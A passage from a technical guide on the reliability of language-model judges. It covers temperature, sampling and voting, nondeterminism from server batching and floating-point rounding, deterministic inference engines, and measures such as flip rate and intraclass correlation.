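Pairwise verdicts lose information in a similar way when the judge sees the two answers in both orders. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.90 in one order and B with probability 0.55 in the other. A program that reads only the letters counts one vote for each answer and records a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 1.35 and B 0.65. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose A, B or a tie, combining its probabilities before picking a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

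Weighted scores are still used. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses them to rate models' written analyses of possible game moves on a scale of 1 to 5.

### When the judge reasons first

If the judge writes an explanation before its score, greedy decoding also applies to every token of the explanation. The score then follows from a single line of reasoning, and it may not be the score the judge would give most often if sampled repeatedly.

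Suppose a judge can open its explanation in three ways (the numbers are invented). With probability 0.40 it points out a factual slip and then gives a score of 2. With probability 0.35 it praises the structure, and with probability 0.25 it praises the clarity, and in both cases it then gives a 4. Over many sampled calls, the judge would give a 4 in 60% of them, and its mean score would be 3.2. At temperature zero it always starts with the most likely opening, the factual slip, and gives a 2.

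Token probabilities at the end of the reply don't reveal this. After writing about the slip, the judge may assign almost all the probability to a 2. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for judging image and video captions, gives the full calculation, where R_j is one possible explanation:

p(score) = Σ_j p(score given R_j) × p(R_j)

In practice it uses a single explanation, which is a good approximation only if different explanations lead to nearly the same expected score. This was true in its own experiments, but in the example above the approximation would be off by 1.2 points.

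Wang, Zhang and Choi found that having a model write an explanation before scoring narrowed the spread of its scores. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o fell from 10.3% of the scoring range to 3.9%. Dropping the explanation made the mean more useful, raising accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B by 6.6 points with the mean and 2.6 points with the greedy score. But small models often needed the explanation when choosing directly between two answers, and one fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it. The explanations were short and came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show that a current reasoning model would judge better with its reasoning turned off.

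Averaging over different lines of reasoning requires sampling several complete replies. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared this with greedy decoding on a benchmark covering nine kinds of task. The table shows correlations with human scores when the prompt included a rubric and a reference answer.

| Judge | Greedy | Majority of five samples | Mean of five samples |
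|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, explanation first | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.641 |

The mean did best in every row, probably because it can be 4.5 when the judge's scores are split evenly between 4 and 5. But the researchers did not report the correlation for a single sampled score, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from sampling and how much from combining the samples.

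### Rating Roulette

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, supply that missing comparison. They ran three open judges, Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Qwen trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B, on three tasks:

- SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.
- SummEval, where it scores summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
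- MT-Bench, limited to the 761 examples with at least two human ratings.

Each judge did every task three times with the same prompts at a temperature of 0.6. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It reads like Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two sets of ratings. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

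| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

No judge reached 0.8 on either task. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of examples. On SummEval, the two reasoning models were fairly consistent about coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were inconsistent about fluency. Adding examples to the SummaC prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the judges' consistency.

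People disagreed on MT-Bench too. The alpha between human raters was 0.478, only a little above the 0.426 between Qwen3 and the human raters.

The researchers then turned sampling off and compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the three runs.

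| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning sampling off lowered performance by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with one sampled run, which was no more than one standard deviation for any judge, and by 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with the majority vote. They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but their results are better evidence for combining several verdicts than for preferring one sampled verdict to one greedy verdict.

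If a judge writes only a pass or fail, a majority vote shouldn't beat greedy decoding, at least with enough votes. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict on an item with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding is then always right, while one sample is right 60% of the time and a majority of three is right 65% of the time. With more votes, the majority approaches the greedy verdict. On an item where the judge is right with probability 0.4, greedy decoding is always wrong, and the majority also tends towards the wrong verdict as votes are added.

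Voting can help a judge that reasons before it scores, because the vote can find the verdict that most of its lines of reasoning reach, as with the 4 in the earlier example. This explanation fits the results for the two reasoning models. It fits Llama's less well, since Llama's prompt asked for only a 0 or a 1, but Llama's accuracy also varied most between runs, so chance may account for much of its gain.

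### Tests that found almost no effect

In January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reported that temperature hardly affected agreement with people. Twelve graduate students had scored 150 items from six benchmarks, and the researchers compared their average scores with those of two judges at four temperatures. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one set is always higher. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 5:

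| Judge | T = 0.1 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.782 |

Agreement fell by 0.016 for Llama and 0.028 for Gemini from the lowest temperature to the highest. With only 150 items, differences this small could be noise. The results for the other two scales rose and fell without a clear trend.

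Other tests also found that temperature had little effect on how well judges' scores agreed with reference scores. In *AgentJudgeBench*, changing the temperature moved judges' agreement with a program's scores by no more than 0.25 percentage points in two pairings of judge and worker. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the mean scores and the correct levels stayed at about 0.88. The ranking was hard to change because averaging five scores removes much of the noise and the replies came from only three widely separated levels.

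Lowering the temperature doesn't fix contradictions in a judge's preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that a small Qwen3 judge's instability within pairs of answers stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 on the harder questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Reconciling the results

Rating Roulette and the January study mostly agree when single verdicts are considered separately from combined ones. Both found that changing the temperature for single verdicts makes little difference to their average agreement with people. Rating Roulette got its larger gain from a majority vote, which Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test in their temperature comparison.

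Their design also reduced how much information greedy decoding could discard. They turned reasoning off, so the score could not depend on one unlucky explanation, and they allowed fractional scores, so the judge could write 4.5 when 4 and 5 both seemed plausible. They didn't test the effect of temperature zero. They also pooled benchmarks where people and judges agreed closely, such as detecting toxic text, with others where agreement was much lower, and the clear cases can hide changes in the doubtful ones.

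*LifeSearch* found that voting over three runs improved accuracy by at most 0.42 points for any of its 11 judge configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same decision every time on 98% of the items, so a vote could change the result on only the other 2%. The judges in *Rating Roulette* changed their verdicts much more often, so voting had more to correct.

A direct test would have the same judge score the same human-labelled items using four methods, each with reasoning on and off: one greedy verdict, one sampled verdict, the average or majority of five samples, and a probability-weighted score from one call. If this explanation is right, the single greedy and single sampled verdicts should agree with people about equally well. Weighting should help most when reasoning is off and ties are common, and combining samples should help most when different lines of reasoning lead to different verdicts.

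An operator can run a small version of this test on the labelled answers already collected for choosing a judge. Collecting one greedy verdict and five sampled verdicts for each of 200 answers takes 1,200 calls in total, or about $31 at the Opus price above. If the combined sampled verdicts don't agree with people better than the greedy ones do, there is no reason to pay for five calls per answer in the full evaluation.

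## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score

Scores still change between identical runs with the temperature set to zero, even though a judge at that setting always takes the most probable token and so should give the same answer the same score. Sometimes the evaluation software never sends the setting. When the software does send it, small rounding differences on the server can change which token is the most probable. Many of the newest models no longer accept the setting.

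### When the software never sends the setting

Operators usually run a judge through a test harness, a program that collects the worker's answers, passes them to the judge and adds up the verdicts. If the harness doesn't set a temperature, the provider applies its own default, which is often 1.0.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source harness for safety evaluations, called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, a number that lets software repeat the same random draws. The provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Over 20 identical runs, the least stable items passed about as often as they failed.

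Setting the temperature to zero made these flips rarer but did not stop them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and 1 or 2 of the 7 items changed verdict even with top_k set to 1, which restricts the model to its most probable token. All 7 items were borderline between pass and fail, so this result does not estimate how often ordinary items flip. Less extreme instability is also common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for its two judges at temperature zero.

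A few borderline items can decide the result when an evaluation has a pass mark. Suppose a model must pass 95 of 100 safety items. The judge always passes 92 of its answers, always fails 1, and passes each of the other 7 half the time. The model needs at least 3 of those 7 to pass, which happens in 77% of runs. In the other 23%, the model fails with the same answers.

Tamba recommends that harnesses report, alongside the score, how often the judge gives different results for the same input. An operator should also inspect the request that the harness actually sends, because a missing setting produces no error.

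### How server load changes a score

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

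Real hardware keeps more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the additions gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why a judge's score changes, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. The calculations that produce a token also normally don't depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation for the changes, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that it is mostly wrong for language models. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

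The size of the batch does vary. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. This can change a score in four steps:

1. When the server is busy, there are enough requests to occupy every core. Each core can add up all the numbers for its own requests, one after another.
2. When the server is quiet, some cores would be idle. The software splits each request's sum between several cores and then combines their partial sums.
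3. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, so they give slightly different logits for the same request.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one has the higher logit.

In the earlier example of a judge scoring an answer from 1 to 5, the logits for 4 and 5 were 2.223 and 2.179, a gap of 0.044. Many servers calculate in bfloat16, a compact format in which neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding errors of a few steps could reverse the order. The probabilities would change only slightly, from 46% for a 4 and 44% for a 5 to the reverse. This would be too small to notice at temperature 1, but at temperature zero it would change the score from 4 to 5.

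*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges choosing the safer of two answers changed their preferences between runs, even at temperature zero. The paper notes that this may not be a fault, because a judge whose preference changes so easily has probably found the two answers about equally safe. It recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results.

That interpretation works best for a judge that gives its score immediately. If the judge writes an explanation first, a near-tie between two ordinary words can change the rest of the explanation and therefore the score, even when the judge would otherwise have clearly preferred one score.

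In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

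But different wording often leads to the same conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. The table shows how many problems got different response text or a different final answer when the load changed.

| Model | Text changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
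| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points for either model, because changes from wrong to right largely offset changes from right to wrong. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that reasons before its verdict should behave similarly. If so, server load matters little for an average over many items, but much more when a decision depends on a single verdict.

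The hardware and software also affect the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs, or the batch size, could change a model's replies. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the server, can affect the score more than the load does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models in four engines, with batches of four requests. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored between 74.07% and 78.62% on the mathematics problems, depending on the engine. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, scores differed by only 0.22 points between engines. An operator who moves a judge to another engine should recheck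 its verdicts, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by making the order of additions independent of the batch size, which it calls batch invariance. The hardest step to make batch-invariant is attention, in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger parts when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

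Batch invariance made generation slower. With a small model on one GPU, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open inference engine, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

Open engines soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used engine, built on the new code within weeks. Operators can now turn on a deterministic mode in either SGLang or vLLM with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta feature, tested on models including gpt-oss-120b, several DeepSeek models and many versions of Qwen and Llama.

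SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a deterministic mode that also works above temperature zero, where the same seed always produces the same reply and different seeds produce varied ones. An operator can therefore combine several lines of reasoning by averaging a judge's sampled scores from five fixed seeds, and get the same average on every rerun.

The speed penalty can be severe. Xin and colleagues measured the time per token at 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard figure for the two engines' deterministic modes, although some of the worst results came from overloaded servers. Three projects from 2026 aim to reduce it:

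- *Detent* keeps the fast calculation methods but fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard figure.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to the same shape while the model writes its replies. This works because most calculation methods give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. It handled 15% to 324% more work in a given time than batch-invariant methods.
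- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the total time. The vLLM mode more than doubled it.

Evaluations rarely need instant replies, so an operator may accept the slower modes and pay for the extra GPU time.

A deterministic mode doesn't remove every difference either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing complete sets of logits, bit by bit. They varied the batch and three other things:

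- whether the engine processed a long prompt in one piece or several;
- whether it read a passage as part of the prompt or wrote the same passage one token at a time;
- whether it recalculated the start of a prompt or reused stored results.

On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison with both attention methods tested. SGLang's mode passed every comparison with one method, but with the other it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing. On Gemma 3 4B, both engines had mismatches in every category. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so an operator should check that list before choosing a judge. A mismatch in the logits could change a token and even a verdict, though it doesn't necessarily do either.

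Judge prompts usually begin with the same instructions and rubric, so reusing stored results for that text saves money. In an engine's standard mode, however, this reuse can change the logits. With standard vLLM, only 3 of 14 comparisons between fresh and reused results matched exactly. The first answer in a run, judged before the rubric's results are stored, could therefore be processed slightly differently from later answers.

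Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its design gives repeatable logits, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software. The engine generates replies faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

### Providers that have removed the setting

None of these modes helps with a model that an operator can reach only through its provider. Many such models no longer have a temperature setting.

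Anthropic removed the option to change the temperature with Claude Opus 4.7. Since then, requests have returned an error if they set a non-default value for temperature or for top_k and top_p, which limit the tokens the model can draw. The company's migration guide says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models, and recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead.

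OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature setting, and any request for token probabilities, whenever reasoning is on. Some GPT-6 models can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting but ignore it. The change applies to all later releases, and Google says future generations will return an error if a request sets a temperature, so a judge from the Gemini 4 family presumably won't honour temperature zero either. To make replies more consistent, Google suggests putting explicit rules in the system instruction, which accompanies each request. Clearer rules may leave fewer borderline cases, but they don't stop the model from drawing tokens at random.

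| Model | Request for temperature zero | Does turning reasoning off help? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Error | Reasoning is always on |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | Error | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unsupported with reasoning on | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | No |

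The entry for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which also says that reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5. One plausible reason for these changes is that developers train reasoning models on sampled replies, so other settings may make them perform worse.

An error is safer for an operator than a setting that has no effect. A harness written for temperature zero will run normally on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting, and its records may still list the temperature as zero. A harness that drops the setting after an error creates a similar problem unless it records the change. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the harness left out the temperature for one worker, Kimi K2.6, which rejects a value of zero. The paper discloses this and notes that the model's answers are therefore not repeatable.

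In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 judged sixteen of the workers at temperature zero, while Opus 4.8, which doesn't accept that setting, judged the other four. Independent judges regraded 100 items and agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.88. This agreement is reassuring about the grades in general, but small differences between workers graded by different judges could still come from the change of judge.

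*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also used a mixture of temperatures. Its main language-model judges all ran at temperature zero except GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis uses as its grader and which has a fixed temperature of 1.0.

Losing the temperature setting may be less serious than losing token probabilities. Temperature zero made the judges in *LifeSearch* only slightly more consistent, whereas operators need token probabilities for probability-weighted scores and some escalation thresholds.

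In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded replies using the probability of its next token. When Anthropic checked the results with GPT-5, token probabilities weren't available, so it used GPT-5's written verdicts and could not match the two judges' confidence thresholds exactly.

### What an operator can still do

An operator who needs identical scores should run an open model on a server they control, using a deterministic mode that its developers have tested with that model. They should record the exact model files, the engine and its version, the GPU type and count, and the numerical format, since changing any of these can alter the result. Before relying on the setup, the operator can judge the same few hundred answers twice, once when the server is quiet and once when it is busy, and compare the replies.

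vLLM's tested list includes a capable judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which did about as well as much more expensive judges in Grayzel's test with reference solutions. When there is no reference solution, the best models available only through a provider may be enough of an improvement to justify less consistent scores.

If the judge has to run on a provider's servers, a model may still accept temperature zero if its reasoning can be turned off. Among the GPT-6 models, these are Terra, the original Sol and Luna. Turning reasoning off also makes token probabilities available again. The operator should first check whether this makes the judge less accurate, especially on mathematics and code. Scores may still vary a little, because the operator can't control how the provider batches requests.

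Storing verdicts works with any judge. The harness saves each full reply with the model name, the prompt, the worker's answer and the settings. If a later request is identical, the harness uses the saved reply instead of calling the judge. Anyone with the file can then reproduce the published score exactly. Reusing replies also saves money when only part of an evaluation changes. If 500 of 10,000 answers change, judging only those with Opus 5.5 costs $13 instead of $260.

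A stored verdict is a single draw. If the judge happened to give a 5 to an answer it would usually score as a 4, the file keeps the 5. The operator should therefore call the judge again on a sample of stored items to see how many verdicts change, but should never keep rerunning an item until the judge gives a preferred verdict.

For models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, repeated calls are the main way to reduce random variation. For the answer with almost equal chances of a 4 and a 5, averaging five scores at temperature 1 reduces the standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.29. Each call must generate a new reply, because averaging copies of a stored reply does not reduce the variation.

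Repetition helps less when a result is close to a pass mark. In the invented safety test, the model reached the mark of 95 passes in 77% of single runs, and averaging the totals from five runs raises that to 84%. A majority vote on each item doesn't help here, because an item that passes half the time in single calls also passes half the time by majority vote, with any odd number of votes. A person should decide such items, or the operator should rewrite the part of the rubric that leaves them undecided.

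## Measuring whether a judge repeats itself

A single run doesn't show how much of a score is due to chance. To find out, an operator has to send the same requests again and compare the verdicts:

1. Choose at least 100 real worker answers, with about as many close calls as the real evaluation will have, since these are the most likely to change.
2. Fix everything about each request, including the exact model version, the prompt, the order of the answers, the reasoning effort and any temperature setting.
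3. Turn off the harness's store of past replies, because a saved reply always agrees with itself.
4. Send every request at least three times.
5. Record every verdict, and count replies with no readable verdict separately.

### Flip rate

For verdicts such as pass or fail, the usual measure is the flip rate. For one item it is

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of repeats)

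If a judge picks answer A 43 times in 50 and answer B 7 times, its flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14%.

Two runs contradict each other more often than that. If f is the flip rate on a two-way choice, the first run can give the usual verdict and the second the other one, or the reverse. Each has a probability of f(1 − f), so

chance that two runs disagree = 2f(1 − f) = 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

The chance that three runs all agree is 0.86³ + 0.14³, or 64%. The same judge is therefore 86%, 76% or 64% consistent, depending on whether a paper compares each run with the usual verdict, compares runs in pairs, or requires three identical runs. *Rating Roulette* used the strictest test and found that Qwen3-32B repeated itself on 61.3% of MT-Bench examples. If the judge were choosing between two options and every item were equally unstable, that result would correspond to a flip rate of only about 15%.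 *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) applies the same strict test to scores from 0 to 100, where a change of one point counts as much as a change of forty.

The formula for two runs applies to one item at a time. If half the items never flip and the other half flip 28% of the time, the average flip rate is still 14%, but two runs disagree on 20% of items, not the 24% you would get by applying the formula to the average.

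The flip rate also tends to be too low when there are few repeats. If a judge is equally likely to give either verdict on an item, the flip rate averages 25% over three repeats, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty. The share of pairs of runs that disagree doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of repeats.

Norman and colleagues use "flip rate" for something else, the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places.

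### Intraclass correlation and omega

For numerical scores, a flip rate treats a slip from 7 to 8 like a slip from 7 to 2. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of the change into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between runs + leftover variance)

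The version of the intraclass correlation that suits a judge, ICC(2,1), measures the reliability of a single score rather than an average, and is lower when one whole run is stricter than another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, defining reliability as the share of score variance that reflects real differences between models.

The ICC depends on how much the answers' scores differ from one another, as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the answers' usual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the ICC is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.36), or 0.64. If the usual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the ICC is 4/(4 + 0.36), or 0.92. An operator should therefore report the standard deviation of repeated scores next to the ICC.

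Averaging k scores raises the ICC to

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

so an ICC of 0.575 for one score becomes 0.80 for the average of three.

McDonald's omega, another measure from psychology, describes the combined result of all the repeats. If the repeats' errors are independent,

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

where λ is how strongly one repeat follows the judgment that all the repeats share, and θ is that repeat's random error. When the repeats are equally good, omega equals the ICC of their average. It therefore rises with the number of repeats and isn't comparable with the ICC of a single score.

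Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small open models pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times. Omega was 1 at temperature zero, on the researchers' own hardware, and between 0.42 and 0.80 at higher temperatures. These values are hard to interpret because the judges chose letters from A to E, which have no numerical order. Agreement between the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1 depending on which of the 100 repeats the researchers used, so a single run is also a poor basis for measuring agreement between judges.

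### The coin-flip study

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, gives the most detailed count of flips. It covers 29 questions in ten categories, from coding to ethics, with one answer to each from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1.0 and ten times at temperature zero.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1.0 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
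| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions that never flipped | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

(A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.)

Few questions had a flip rate near the two judges' mean of 13.6%. Yagubyan divided the questions into 14 easy ones, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, and 15 hard ones, with an average of 23.6%. Knowledge and role-play questions were mostly stable, while coding, writing and reasoning questions flipped most.

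Each judge also scored every answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a single score a margin of error of ±1.2 points. The two answers to a question usually differed by much less, on average 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In many comparisons, then, the judges were choosing between answers they rated almost equally.

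Yagubyan chose closely matched answers as a stress test. Both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, so an evaluation with a wider range of quality should produce fewer flips. The judges came from one provider, and one of them graded its own answers. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some flips may come from the order rather than from chance. This matters most at temperature zero, where GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one question. A judge that always chose the first answer would have about the same flip rate.

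With only 29 questions, the averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini runs from 7.7% to 19.4%, even though it is based on 1,450 verdicts. More repeats of the same questions would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the sample. Judging about 480 questions three times each would take about the same number of calls and estimate the average more precisely.

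A much larger test by Norman and colleagues supports the temperature-zero figure for GPT-4o-mini. Over 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the model's runs matched its most common verdict 97.5% of the time, a flip rate of 2.5%. The flip rate was 6.1% on the harder JudgeBench items.

### How many votes to take

Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result more stable. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 86% of the time on every item. Three votes produce that verdict if all three agree on it or exactly two do:

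0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.947

Yagubyan drew random samples of the 50 votes and checked how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. One vote matched 86.6% of the time, three votes matched only about 90%, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%.

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that all items are equally unstable. The last column below uses an invented set of 100 two-way items. The judge gives its usual verdict 98% of the time on 65 of them and 64% of the time on the other 35, so the average is still 86%.

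| Votes per item | Match with usual verdict, all items at 86% | Match with usual verdict, uneven items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 94.2% |

The uneven set is close to what Yagubyan found. Three votes almost always give the usual verdict on the 65 stable items, so more votes on them add little. On the other 35, three votes give the usual verdict only 70% of the time.

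It is therefore cheaper to take a few votes on every item and add more only where those votes disagree. In the uneven set, three votes on every item take 300 calls and leave about 28 items with a split vote. Eight more votes on each of those add about 224 calls, for a total of about 524. The result matches the judge's usual verdict 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% when every item gets 11 votes, which takes 1,100 calls. For 10,000 answers at the Opus 5.5 price of $0.026 per verdict, the cost is about $1,360 instead of $2,860.

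Some items will still be split after 11 votes, and the operator should record these as ties or refer them to a person. The operator should also set the rule for extra votes before seeing any verdicts, and keep every vote.

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 votes at temperature zero for reproducible evaluations, and 50 for decisions such as a model release. But these counts are based on results at temperature 1.0. At temperature zero, a single verdict from GPT-4o-mini already matched its usual one about 97% of the time, so 10 votes on every item would mostly repeat the same verdict. The two-stage rule adapts to this, since a steadier judge produces fewer split votes.

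### Stable votes can be wrong

More votes bring the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how little repetition does for accuracy. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and at a temperature of 0.7. The study was preregistered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The variation in scores had these sources:

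| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter than others overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay differently | 7.8% |

Repeating one judge's score reduces only the last source, which had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three scores lowers that to 25. For nine of the twelve judges, a single score was dependable by a common standard (0.80 on a measure similar to the ICC), and the other three needed the average of two. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those nine, scored the essays an average of 189 points below the human reference, even after averaging its three scores. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, but moved no judge's average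 by more than 9 points.

### Five models scoring the same answers

Scores can also vary more on one criterion than on another. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) took questions and answers from a company's internal chatbot and had five models score the answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1.

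Completeness scores varied the most. The prompt told judges to score whether the answer was a complete response but didn't specify how much a complete answer should contain, so each judge had to interpret this. In one case, the chatbot explained why it couldn't supply a diagram. Gemini scored this 1 for completeness because the explanation was full, while a GPT model scored it 0.5 because the chatbot hadn't suggested anywhere else to look. If both readings are plausible to a judge, its score could change from run to run.

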